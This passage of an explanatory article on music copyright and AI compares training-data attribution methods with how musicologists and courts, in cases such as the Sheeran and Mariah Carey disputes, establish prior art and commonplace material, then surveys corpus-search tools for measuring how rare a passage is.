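| New unlearning method | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The earlier method did little better than chance. Its lists of top-ranked images for two different outputs overlapped by 26% to 40%, compared with 2% for random lists and about 3% to 4% for the new method. This looks like partial score collapse, which is a good reason to retest the music scores. Those scores may not have collapsed, because Choi and colleagues tuned the method separately for their model.

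The new method's results are strong evidence that it finds influential groups, but weaker evidence about rare sources, because 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images. The same share of Sony's music collection would be 2,300 tracks, and the test could succeed whether one of those tracks supplied the melody or all of them supplied the style.

### What an outsider can do

A songwriter usually can't inspect a commercial model's parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether someone could train a substitute model on the same data and compute attribution scores on that model. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, even at a different size. It failed when the architectures didn't match, even if the substitute also learned from the original model's outputs.

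Scores from untrained models were also somewhat informative. This reduces the computation needed for attribution, but it means scores can be useful on average without depending on what a particular model learned. A substitute model is probably better for finding shared patterns than for telling whether the original model memorised one song, since memorisation varies with model size, training order and chance.

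All these experiments assume access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite Suno as an example of a service that accepts requests from outsiders but does not disclose its architecture. Even a songwriter with the full training data would therefore have trouble choosing a suitable substitute model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but these don't include the recordings needed to compute attribution scores.

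An outsider without access to the training data can try membership inference, which tests whether a particular song was in the training set. Many such tests use the model's loss on the song, which a service that returns only audio does not reveal. The songwriter can still generate many outputs and compare them with the song. A long, close match would be evidence of copying, especially if the prompt didn't describe the melody, but finding no match would not show that the model had never trained on the song.

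## How forensic musicologists show that material is common

A songwriter who can't inspect a model can still compare its output with other music. Forensic musicologists, who analyse music for legal disputes, compare songs by human writers in the same way. They look for prior art, meaning earlier works that contain the disputed element. If the melody in the opening case also occurs in a dozen older songs, the attribution tool's top-ranked song is probably not a distinctive source, even if the model learned the tune from it.

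### From two recordings to a list of shared elements

A US lawsuit over two songs called "All I Want for Christmas Is You" shows the procedure in detail. Andy Stone, who performs as Vince Vance, and Troy Powers claimed that Mariah Carey and Walter Afanasieff's 1994 hit copied the lyrics, structure, chords and melody of their 1989 song. The US District Court for the Central District of California, in *Stone v. Carey* (2025), describes how the defence's musicologist, Lawrence Ferrara, worked:

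1. Transcribe both songs and move them into the same key.
2. Compare structure, harmony, rhythm, melody and lyrics, separately and in combination, to find what the songs share.
3. Search earlier works for the shared elements.
4. Discount the elements that are common and compare the whole songs again.

Ferrara found that the chords in the first eight bars of the verses matched only in bars 1 and 4, where both songs had a C chord. In the melody of the title phrase, no corresponding notes had the same pitch or length. The remaining similarity was in the words, so he reviewed 38 earlier Christmas songs and found at least 19 that expressed the idea in the title, several in almost the same words. Nathaniel Lewis, an English professor also working for the defence, found 12 earlier works with the title phrase or a slight variation of it. Ferrara did not search for earlier melodies or chords, because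 he had found no relevant musical similarity between the two songs.

For the eight bars in the opening case, a musicologist would quickly find many older songs with the same four chords and set the chords aside. The melody would take longer, because only parts of it match the song note for note, and the musicologist would have to search older songs for each matching phrase as well as for the whole melody. The musicologist would then base the comparison on the phrases that no earlier song contains.

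Experts sometimes discount common material before step 3. In Musicologize's *Some Thoughts on Arnstein*, McBrearty explains that nine matching notes in a row may look very unlikely by chance, but mean little to a musicologist who recognises them as a scale or a broken chord. This saves time, but it relies on the expert's memory and leaves no list of songs for others to check.

German courts follow a similar routine. *Von der „armseligen Allerweltsfloskel“ zur „schöpferischen Eigenart“*, a study of all German lawsuits over musical plagiarism between 1966 and 2020, identifies a recurring four-step examination. The courts focus mainly on how similar the works are and whether the law protects the shared material. Melody is the most prominent musical factor in their examination.

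### Counting the songs before "Let's Get It On"

Ferrara was also the defence's expert in a dispute over chords. Structured Asset Sales, a firm that buys shares in song royalties, claimed that Ed Sheeran and Amy Wadge's "Thinking Out Loud" (2014) copied "Let's Get It On" (1973), by Ed Townsend and Marvin Gaye. Its main argument concerned a four-chord progression and the harmonic rhythm (the timing of the chord changes), in which the second and fourth changes come slightly before the beat.

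The firm accepted that copyright protected neither element alone. It relied on a rule called selection and arrangement, under which copyright can protect an original way of choosing and combining unoriginal elements.

In May 2023 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran*, dismissed the case. The judge, Louis Stanton, cited these counts from the defence's expert reports:

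| Element of "Let's Get It On" | Songs released before it | Songs released between it and "Thinking Out Loud" |
|---|---|---|
| Chord progression | At least 29 | 23 |
| Harmonic rhythm | At least 8 | 15 |
| Both together | At least 4 | At least 2 |

The four earlier songs with virtually the same combination were "Georgy Girl", "Since I Lost My Baby", "Downtown" and "Get Off of My Cloud". Beginners' books for guitar and piano taught the progression. Sheeran had used the harmonic rhythm, or something like it, in at least 20 of his own songs before "Thinking Out Loud".

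The last column of the table is much weaker evidence than the one before it. Stanton acknowledged that later songs cannot show whether the combination was original in 1973, since their writers may have learned it from "Let's Get It On". Counts in a training corpus need the same caution because the corpus mixes earlier and later songs.

#### Why the combination failed

In September 2022, Stanton refused to dismiss the case because he considered the originality of the combination a question for trial. He changed his mind after deciding that a protectable combination needs "numerous" elements. He reasoned that a mosaic can be original even if its chips are not, but that it needs more than one or two chips. The harmonic rhythm was also just the way to play the progression, so the two elements were practically one. Stanton set no minimum number, but noted that courts had rejected musical combinations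 of three, four and eight elements.

In November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (published by FindLaw). But it declined to adopt the rule about numbers because originality is hard to reduce to a count.

That seems right, because a count is easy to inflate. Suppose five elements each occur independently in a tenth of all songs. All five then occur together in only one song in 100,000, so a plaintiff with a long enough list of ordinary features could make almost any song look unique.

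When elements depend on each other, combining them adds even less originality than their number suggests. The plaintiff's expert, John Covach, wanted to include a bass line in the combination. The sheet music that defined the copyright did not contain it, but Covach called it the most obvious one to play under those chords. The appeal judges replied that such an obvious bass line could not make the combination more original. In the calculation above, adding the bass line would not reduce the share of songs by another factor of ten.

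The appeal judges had several reasons of their own for rejecting the claim:

- Covach did not dispute that at least two earlier songs had the same combination, and gave no evidence that it was distinctive beyond calling it "unmistakable" and "noteworthy".
- Protecting such a basic combination risked giving one owner a monopoly over a building block that other songwriters need.
- The melodies and lyrics of the two songs did not resemble each other.
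- The progressions were not quite the same. In C major, "Let's Get It On" would go C, E minor, F, G, and "Thinking Out Loud" would go C, C, F, G.

### Two uses of an earlier song

Covach also objected that the most popular recordings of two of the earlier songs lacked the combination. In response, the Second Circuit distinguished between two reasons for citing prior art.

One purpose of citing an earlier recording is to show that an element is unoriginal. The evidence only has to show that songwriters already used the element, so it doesn't matter how popular the recording was or whether Sheeran had ever heard it.

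The other reason is to show that a similarity may not come from copying the plaintiff. The defendant points to a common source, an earlier work that both songwriters could have borrowed from. Here popularity does matter, because a recording that neither songwriter knew cannot explain why their songs are alike.

A single earlier song is usually weaker evidence that a melody is unoriginal than that two later songwriters drew on the same source. Vanderbilt Law School's *When Prior Art Applies to Copyright Law* explains that two people who independently create similar works can each own a copyright. One forgotten song with the same melody therefore does not prove that the later writer's melody was unoriginal. If dozens of songs contain the melody, it starts to look like something any songwriter might use. But one earlier song may be enough to explain a similarity if both songwriters knew it well.

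Suppose a musicologist finds the melody from the opening case in six old hymns, none of which is in the training corpus in any version. The hymns are good evidence that the melody is common, but they do not explain how the model produced it, because the model never trained on them. It could still have learned the melody from the top-ranked song. If the corpus does contain recordings of the hymns, they are also possible sources, and an analyst should compare their influence with the song's.

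### Access and coincidence in "Shape of You"

An English case from 2022 dealt mainly with the second use. Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue claimed that a short passage in "Shape of You", which Sheeran wrote with Steven McCutcheon and John McDaid, copied the hook of their song "Oh Why". Both passages climb the first four notes of a minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop and blues. Both also use a chant, "Oh I" or "Oh why", sung with harmonies an octave away.

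Partly because of the musicologists' examples, the judge in *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors* (Zacaroli, 2022) found that Sheeran had not copied the hook, deliberately or subconsciously. Britney Spears's "(You Drive Me) Crazy" contains exactly the same tune, though not within a single bar, and a guitar riff in Led Zeppelin's "Heartbreaker" comes close. But nobody found an earlier song with the same notes, sung and harmonised in the same way.

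The judge, Zacaroli, also looked for sources inside "Shape of You" itself. Its bass part loops through the same four notes, and several of its melodies have a similar outline. Recordings from the day of writing show how the passage developed, with Sheeran singing the tune to "heya" at 11:46 and to "Oh I" at 12:29. Zacaroli thought the idea had probably grown out of a chant in "No Diggity", a song Sheeran had performed and recorded.

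A music model leaves no such record of its drafts. The nearest substitutes are attribution scores and retraining tests, which estimate what the training data contributed but do not show how the model arrived at a particular phrase.

#### How much access proves

"Oh Why" had 12,914 YouTube views after more than two years, and the radio had played it twice, late at night. Its writers never sent it to Sheeran. They suggested several mutual acquaintances who might have played it to him, but Zacaroli found this speculative and concluded that Sheeran had not heard it.

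How much evidence of access a court needs depends partly on the music. Zacaroli explained that limited evidence may be enough to make the accused songwriter answer the claim if the earlier work is intricate or highly individual and the later one is very close to it, but not if the earlier work is simple and made from common elements. Showing that a song was online is also not enough, since tens of thousands of new songs appear online every day.

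For a model, access means having trained on the song. A developer's records may prove this far more firmly than a chain of acquaintances could prove that Sheeran heard "Oh Why". But a model trained on millions of songs had access to all of them, so access is little help in identifying which one a common phrase came from.

#### A one-in-a-million match

Chokri's lawyer argued that the chance of two passages this similar appearing within months of each other was one in a million. Zacaroli treated this as only a starting point, because coincidences are not uncommon and people notice them only when two songs are alike.

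So many songs are released that some will match by accident. If 20,000 new songs go online each day, that is 7.3 million a year. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally matching a given hook, about seven of them would match it. Anyone who searches a catalogue of that size for songs that resemble a hit should therefore expect to find some, and an attribution tool that ranks millions of recordings should be expected to turn up accidental matches too.

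Zacaroli added that the features of the "Oh Why" hook were commonplace individually, but that their combination would have counted as the writers' own intellectual creation. This did not affect the result, because there was no copying. The Second Circuit took the opposite view of the combination of two elements in "Let's Get It On". The cases came under different laws, but the evidence also differed. The defence in New York had earlier songs with the whole combination, while the musicologists in London had found only the individual features of the "Oh Why" hook in other songs.

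### How US courts came to expect a search

Prior art is a term from patent law, which requires an invention to be new and not obvious in light of earlier ones. Copyright has no such requirement, so in theory earlier works matter little except as sources that both songs may have drawn on. *Authoring Prior Art* (Fishman and Garcia, 2023) reports that in practice, parties in music cases increasingly discuss earlier works, and judges increasingly hold it against those who do not.

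Fishman and Garcia attribute much of this change to a small group of expert witnesses. According to Lisa Larrimore Ouellette's review for Jotwell, ten experts wrote the 50 reports in the study, and one of them wrote 23 of the 29 reports for defendants. In interviews, six experts described searching for prior art as part of their duty, to judge both whether someone copied and how creatively important a similarity is. Judges may also find it harder to compare songs than novels or films. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, now requires expert testimony in music cases.

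Agreement among ten experts is less convincing if one of them writes most of the reports for one side. However, Vanderbilt Law School reports that the experts had little contact with one another outside the courtroom, so they are less likely to have just adopted a shared position.

JD Supra's *What Does "Prior Art" Mean in Copyright Law?* points out that neither the district court nor the Ninth Circuit explained the term "prior art" in the rulings it discusses. The courts may have meant only "other artistic works", or they may have been using earlier works to decide how much protection a song deserves.

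#### Cases with a missing search

*Johannsongs-Publishing Ltd. v. Rolf Lovland* (2020), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes a claim that "You Raise Me Up" copied an Icelandic song. The defendants argued that the similarities also occurred in prior art and in songs no longer under copyright, and they won without a trial. The judge excluded the plaintiff's expert report because it had not filtered out similarities that came from earlier works.

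The California court relied on that case in March 2025 when it excluded both of Stone and Powers's musicologists. Neither had searched for prior art before giving an opinion, and both counted similarities that they admitted were commonplace. One of them, Matthew Sakakeeny, estimated that half of the earlier song's lyrics appeared in the later song, either copied or modified, but the chart behind this figure listed "silver bells" and "sleigh rides" as matches for "sleigh bells". Stone and Powers were left with no expert evidence to answer the defence's reports, and Carey won without a trial.

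The other expert, Robert Fink, submitted a report that was also flawed. It was six paragraphs long, he called it preliminary, and it relied on a rule the Ninth Circuit had abolished. That rule let a plaintiff with strong evidence of access prove less similarity.

A case over "Don't Be Shy", by Karol G and Tiësto, followed the same pattern. The defence's law firm, Pryor Cashman, says the plaintiff's expert had not reviewed relevant prior art. Marks Gray's *Don't Be Shy Case Illustrates How Important True Experts Are* adds that this expert misidentified chords and keys, and that the plaintiff's weak evidence of access also played a part. These cases show that omitting the search for prior art can seriously damage a plaintiff's case, but they provide little evidence of what happens when both sides search well.

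#### When both sides have credible experts

The dispute over the drum pattern behind much of reggaeton has been harder to resolve. Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the judge refused both sides' requests for partial judgment without a trial because their experts gave credible but conflicting accounts. McBrearty, in Musicologize's *The Reggaeton Case Survives Again, And Nothing About It Got Better*, complained that a 44-page ruling neither declared any element of the song "Fish Market" protectable nor excluded any.

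By September the judge had reconsidered and rejected the plaintiffs' theory. As McBrearty describes the ruling in Musicologize's *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case*, a claimed combination has to occur in a named work, so a plaintiff cannot assemble one from elements scattered across a catalogue. This rule is also useful for attribution. If an output shares its chords with one song, its drum pattern with a second and its bass line with a third, none of the three is the source of the combination.

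### What a list of earlier songs leaves open

Each side hires its own expert, and the two experts have opposite incentives when describing an element. A loose description fits more earlier songs, which helps the defence, while a strict one lets the plaintiff dismiss those songs as different. In the Carey case, at least 19 earlier works fit the loose description "songs with this idea", and 12 fit "works with this phrase".

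The description also changes how similar the two disputed songs look. Fink found four corresponding pitches in the title phrases of the Christmas songs by ignoring rhythm. Ferrara compared both pitch and rhythm and found no matching notes.

One safeguard is to use the same description of the chord progression when comparing the two songs and when searching earlier ones. The progressions in "Let's Get It On" and "Thinking Out Loud" differ in their second chord, so a description that covers both must allow for that difference, and it must allow for it in earlier songs too. If the plaintiff insists on the exact chords of "Let's Get It On", fewer earlier songs match, but "Thinking Out Loud" doesn't match either.

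Another option, proposed by the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet and described in Ouellette's review, is to ask whether the accused work is any closer to the plaintiff's work than to the prior art. Ferrara's findings on the Christmas songs suggest how this could work. He found no significant musical similarity between the two disputed songs, but did find some between Stone and Powers's song and a 1964 Bobby Vinton recording.

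#### No agreed number of examples

No fixed number of earlier songs makes an element common. Two undisputed examples of the combination in "Let's Get It On" were enough for the Second Circuit. In an earlier case it cited, about the lyric "holla back", the defendants had found more than 30 songs from the period with the same phrase.

The counts are also hard to compare because experts rarely report how many songs they searched. Finding 29 songs with a progression would suggest that it is common if the expert examined 100 songs, but not if the expert searched a million. A defence expert can also stop searching as soon as the list looks long enough. Ferrara did report a total, 38 Christmas songs, but he was looking for similar lyrics, so we can infer little about Christmas songs in general from the share that matched. *Prior Art* (Leo, 2024) describes the evidence in such cases as "selected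 bodies of pre-existing music", which are not random samples.

How an expert finds examples matters more for measuring how common an element is than for showing that it existed before. Two genuine earlier examples prove that a songwriter was not the first to use a combination, however the expert found them, but they cannot show whether it occurs in one song in 100 or one in a million.

#### What the archives miss

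Failing to find an earlier example is weaker evidence than finding one, because no archive contains all earlier music. A search can easily miss an element that only a few songs contain, just as a small sample of a training corpus can miss a rare element.

Some kinds of music are probably missing from archives more often than others, because written melodies and famous recordings are easier to find than music that people passed on by ear. A musicologist who finds no earlier example of the eight-bar melody can reasonably call it unusual in the music searched, but cannot prove that it is unique.

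### Weighting a melody by how rare its phrases are

Statistics from a large collection of songs could replace some of these judgements. Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) studied whether algorithms that measure melodic similarity could predict court decisions in plagiarism cases. One approach gives shared phrases more weight if they are rare in a reference corpus, which is the body of works used to count how often an element occurs.

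Suppose someone splits a melody into ten short phrases and looks them up in a corpus of 10,000 songs. Each phrase gets the weight that text search engines use for words, here log(all songs / songs with the phrase). Eight of the phrases are ordinary and occur in 2,500 songs each, so each has a weight of 1.4. The other two occur in only two songs each and have a weight of 8.5. The similarity is then

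total weight of the shared phrases / total weight of all ten phrases

| What the second song shares | Share of phrases | Rarity-weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The eight ordinary phrases | 80% | 39% |
| The two rare phrases | 20% | 61% |

Weighting reverses the ranking, so a song that shares only commonplaces no longer looks like the closest match. It gives a total for every count. It can also apply the same rule to every case, which two opposing experts are unlikely to do.

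The rule still depends on human choices about how to split the melody into phrases and which recordings to group as one song. Longer phrases are nearly always rarer, so splitting the melody differently changes the weights. The rule also weights each phrase separately, so it can miss an unusual order of ordinary phrases, which is the same problem as with selection and arrangement.

#### How well algorithms match the courts

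In *Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (2020), two similarity algorithms, one comparing melodies and the other comparing audio, each agreed with 12 of 17 past copyright decisions (71%). Human listeners agreed with 50% to 60%. Coin tosses would match at least 12 of the 17 decisions about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the algorithms can predict decisions better than chance.

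Yuan, Cronin and colleagues extended the work to 40 cases in 2023. This time people who heard the full recordings did better than the algorithms, with a best accuracy of 83% compared with 75%. Listeners who heard only the melody did worse than those who heard everything, although courts have traditionally treated melody as the main criterion.

These figures show even less about common material. Yuan and colleagues left out cases about whether the disputed material was protectable at all, as they explain in a passage quoted in Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* Their example is two songs whose similarities also occur in public domain works. An algorithm could therefore score well in this test and still fail to detect that two ballads are alike only because they use the same four chords.

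## Measuring how common a passage is in a training corpus

Someone with access to a training corpus can search all of it and knows its size, whereas expert witnesses rarely report how many songs they searched. The steps are much the same as the expert's: choose what to count, find exact and near matches, group copies into works, count the works, compare the result with material outside the corpus, and test combinations. Most of the tools and evidence so far concern text.

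### Exact matches

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a tool of the same name that counts phrases with a suffix array, which is a sorted list of all the positions in a text. The text "to be or not to be" has six positions. Sorting them alphabetically by the words that follow gives:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. "To be" begins entries 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. The software finds the first and last entries by repeatedly halving the list, about 40 times for a trillion tokens. The method works for phrases of any length. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index and searches the raw text instead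 of tokens.

These counts are exact, but they are minimum figures. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used infini-gram to count sentences from six classic novels and points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy. A count of zero can also mean that the server was down, so Nik Khah started every batch with a phrase certain to be in the corpus and discarded the batch if that phrase returned zero.

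### Choosing what to count

An entire output rarely occurs in the corpus, so someone has to decide which parts to look up. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built on infini-gram, automates this for language models with public training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response:

1. From each position in the response, find the longest phrase that also occurs in the corpus. Drop any phrase that lies inside a longer one.
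2. For each remaining phrase, multiply together the corpus frequencies of its tokens. Keep the phrases with the smallest products, up to 5% of the response's length in tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each phrase.
4. Merge overlapping phrases, and rank the documents by the words they share with the prompt and response.

The second step favours long phrases with unusual words. If four words each make up 1% of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is one in 100 million. For two words that each occur once in a million words, the product is one in a trillion, so the shorter phrase ranks higher.

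Multiplying the frequencies of a phrase's individual words is a sensible way to pick matches worth reading, but the product does not measure how common the phrase is. "To be or not to be" contains only ordinary words, although it comes from one play. "Habeas corpus" consists of two rare words, but a huge number of legal documents use it.

Searching for the longest match can also make a stock phrase look rare. "To the best of my knowledge" must occur in very many documents, but if the next three words of the response also match, OLMoTrace reports the longer phrase, which might occur in only two documents. Most of the phrases it finds occur no more than ten times. An analyst should also count the shorter phrases inside each match.

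No single passage length is right for every search. A short passage can match a corpus that doesn't contain the sentence it came from. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that sentences absent from a training corpus still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and 49 at most. A very long passage can miss real copies. When Nik Khah extended phrases from the novels word by word, most kept their count up to 40 words, but some lost most of their matches after 25 because the copies differed in formatting. Paragraphs of 140 words typically had no matches. In the opening case, it would be best to count both the whole melody and each of its phrases.

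### Near matches

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, search for variants of a phrase as well as the phrase itself. Their tool uses word embeddings, which are similar for related words. It builds up variants one word at a time and drops any that do not occur in the corpus, so it can search 1.4 trillion tokens in about 0.3 seconds. A search for "olympics gold medalist" produced these results, among others:

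| Phrase | Similarity to the query | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |

An exact search would find 838 of the 119,616 gold medallists in the table, or 0.7%. No score cut-off includes all of the gold and none of the silver, because the silver medallists score higher than one of the spellings for gold, so someone still has to read the matches.

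Small changes can also make a distinctive passage look common. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many programs share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace became much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top.

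### From copies to works

Suppose the famous lyric with 5,000 fan postings is in a corpus of 1,000,000 works, and a stock phrase occurs once in each of 5,000 other works. The raw counts are equal, but the rarity weight, ln(works in the corpus / work count), separates them:

| | Famous line | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Work count | 1 | 5,000 |
| Rarity weight | 13.8 | 5.3 |

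Using the raw count in the formula would give 5.3 for both.

A raw count can mean little, as Nik Khah's figures show. A sentence from *Moby-Dick* occurred about 100 times in one large training corpus and about 10 times in another. A sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred 5 times in the first corpus and 14 times in the second. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the two corpora's counts was only 0.15. Nearly all of these sentences presumably appear in only one work in each corpus, so the raw counts mostly reflect how many copies of each book the developers happened to collect.

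Copies are hard to recognise. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the de-duplication of the Lakh MIDI dataset*, studied 178,561 music files that store notes instead of sound. In a subset with artist and song names, 10,355 of 17,184 files were versions of the same song as at least one other file. Searching for identical notes found only 17% of these duplicates. A neural network trained to recognise altered copies found 34%, and a combination of methods found 41%, with about 12% false alarms. If a method recognised only 17% of the 5,000 postings as copies, about 4,150 apparent works would remain, and the famous line's weight would fall from 13.8 to 5.5, almost the same as the stock phrase's.

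Only the matching passages need grouping, and a sample of them may be enough. If an analyst reads 100 of the 5,000 matches at random and all come from one song, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most 3% of the matches come from elsewhere. The raw count then consists mostly of copies, but the work count could still be more than 1, because 3% of 5,000 is 150 matches.

Whether a recording counts as a copy also depends on the element being counted. A cover version does not add to the number of works that use the melody. But if its producer added a drum pattern that the original lacked, the cover counts as a separate use of that pattern.

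### Comparing with material outside the corpus

Rarity weights depend on the corpus used to compute them. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the documents a small language model memorised most were typically those with many rare words, which suggests that rarity weights capture something about how models learn. However, the documents with the highest weights contained text in languages such as Japanese and Hebrew. An everyday Japanese sentence gets a high weight in a mostly English corpus even though it isn't distinctive.

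If a training corpus contains a lot of text written by other models, a phrase that people rarely use could look like a standard human expression. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports 163 occurrences of "a testament to the" per million words in model-generated text and none in a comparable collection of human writing.

An analyst should therefore repeat the count in a reference corpus with a known date and genre. For the eight bars, this could be a collection of published songs and hymns.

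#### How much overlap to expect

People also repeat phrases they have heard, so some overlap between an output and a corpus is normal. To measure this overlap, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and compared the results with 10 terabytes of web text, which stood in for the training data the companies kept secret. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the generated text was in passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text. The median for human writers on similar tasks was zero.

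When these older chatbots wrote about news events from before their training data ended, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events. News stories from both periods share some stock phrases, so the difference suggests that the models had memorised some of the earlier coverage.

The human texts were not all independent. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 film reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other sites. So a count of works containing a passage can be too high even if every text has a different author's name.

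*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared text with the full training corpus of the Pythia models. About 7% of the ten-token sequences generated by the 12-billion-parameter model occurred in the corpus, compared with 2% for human text newer than the corpus. Setting the model to favor more probable words raised its share to 29%, so the expected overlap depends on the generation settings.

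The human texts have to be newer than the corpus because text held back from training may still have copies in the training data. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the held-back documents they examined shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data.

Barmina and colleagues later ran similar tests on three models with public training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, fewer than 1% of outputs contained a match of 50 tokens or more. With no prompt, between 2% and 41% did. Most of the long matches were software licences, code and templates, which occur many times in the training data. But 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained a long match that occurs there only once. The length of a match therefore does not show whether the passage is rare.

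These averages also don't show whether a particular passage is common. Some of the 50-character matches that Aerni and colleagues found were on only a handful of web pages, while others were clichés such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Aerni and colleagues call the line between the two "fuzzy and subjective". That description is fair for matches of one fixed length, but counting the works that contain each phrase would make the line clearer.

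A rare phrase is also not necessarily creative, since it can be clumsy or make no sense. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked expert writers to judge expressions in human and model-generated text. About 91% of the rarest quarter of expressions were not judged creative.

### Testing combinations

Two common elements may be rare together. Suppose that in a corpus of 100,000 songs, 2% use a certain chord progression and 5% use a certain rhythm. If songwriters chose the two independently, the expected number of songs with both would be

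0.02 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 100

Random variation would typically change the count by about 10 songs, so if the actual number is 400, chance is a very poor explanation and the combination is probably a convention.

The two elements may appear together often because both are common in the same genre, even if they have no special connection. Suppose all the songs with either element come from the same 25,000 soul songs. The progression then occurs in 8% of soul songs and the rhythm in 20%, so independent choice within the genre would produce 0.08 × 0.20 × 25,000 = 400 songs with both. Whether or not the elements are specially connected, 400 works already contain the combination, and that number matters more than how far it exceeds the earlier prediction.

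The 400 must be separate works. If 301 of them were recordings of the same song, there would be only 100 works, the number expected under independence.

Infini-gram can retrieve text documents that contain several specified phrases. An analyst would still have to check where the phrases occur in each document, because their positions affect whether they form the same combination. In music, for example, using a chord progression in the verse and a rhythm in the chorus is different from using both in the same bar.

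### Why music is harder to search

A melody is still the same melody in another key. If a singer starts one tone higher, the notes C, E, G, A become D, F♯, A, B, so a search for note names may find nothing. In both cases, the steps between the notes are 4, 3 and 2 semitones up. Similarly, the ratio of each note's length to the previous note's length stays the same when the tempo changes. A suffix array could index these steps and ratios as it indexes words.

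Differences in arrangement are harder to remove. One added ornamental note splits a step into two and breaks the exact match. A new arrangement may also give the melody to another instrument or change the chords under it. This kind of matching requires written notes, so searches of recordings mostly have to use audio embeddings.

Many originality checks for generated music are much simpler. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) describes early studies that looked for the longest sequence of notes copied exactly from the training data. *MIDI-GPT* (2025) compares two grids that show which of 128 pitches sound at each moment, and counts the cells that differ. This count can detect nearly identical copies. But transposing a single-line melody changes two cells at every moment when a note sounds, which is the most that two such melodies can differ, so the transposed copy would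 look as original as an unrelated tune.

*Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) adds a human baseline. It finds the closest match in the training data for every two bars of melody, whether generated by the model, taken from human pieces held back from training, or produced by programs that deliberately copy. The generated melodies were about as close to the training data as the human ones, so the model copied no more than one would expect from new human music.

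This baseline is only reliable if the human pieces are well chosen. At least 38,134 of the 178,561 files that Choi and colleagues studied were duplicates, so a random split would put versions of the same song in both the training data and the human baseline, making copying look normal. The closest match also doesn't show how many other songs contain the same two bars. Finding that out for the eight bars would require counting all the close matches and grouping them by work.

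### Using a model to measure what is generic

Pictures have no words or notes to index, so some researchers use the model itself to estimate roughly how common something is. In *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*, Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to reproduce frequent patterns, so whatever a model fills in by default is probably generic. When they hid part of a photograph of a dog on a bench, the image model Stable Diffusion filled the gap with an empty bench. When they hid the apple in René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man*, it produced a man's face. By this test, the dog on the bench and the apple are less generic than the bench and the face.

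The test also works on text, but not reliably. The language model GPT-2 gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74 as the next word after "put words in someone's". But after "play it by", it gave "yourself" a higher probability than "ear", even though "play it by ear" is a common idiom. So when a model fails to complete a phrase, that is weak evidence that the phrase is distinctive.

In *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024) measure how many made-up words an image model needs to recreate a picture, assuming that familiar things have short descriptions. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* needs only one such word, which makes one of the most recognisable paintings in the world look generic. Like a raw count, the method can make a subject seem common when the training data only contains many copies of one picture. Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that developers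 might need to remove duplicates from the training data before using a model this way.

*Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) compares a picture with a model's typical outputs rather than with the training corpus. The video game character Mario scored as more original than those outputs, but the scores depended on the prompt and were higher for more abstract prompts.

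For text, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compares the probability of a phrase's ending given its beginning with the probability of that ending on its own. It sets the threshold for memorisation using stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", so the result depends on which stock phrases are chosen. A similar test for music would need a list of ordinary progressions and melodies, and someone would have to count works to show that they are ordinary.

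### What the model could have used

A count shows what was available to a model, but not what the model used for a particular output. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output.

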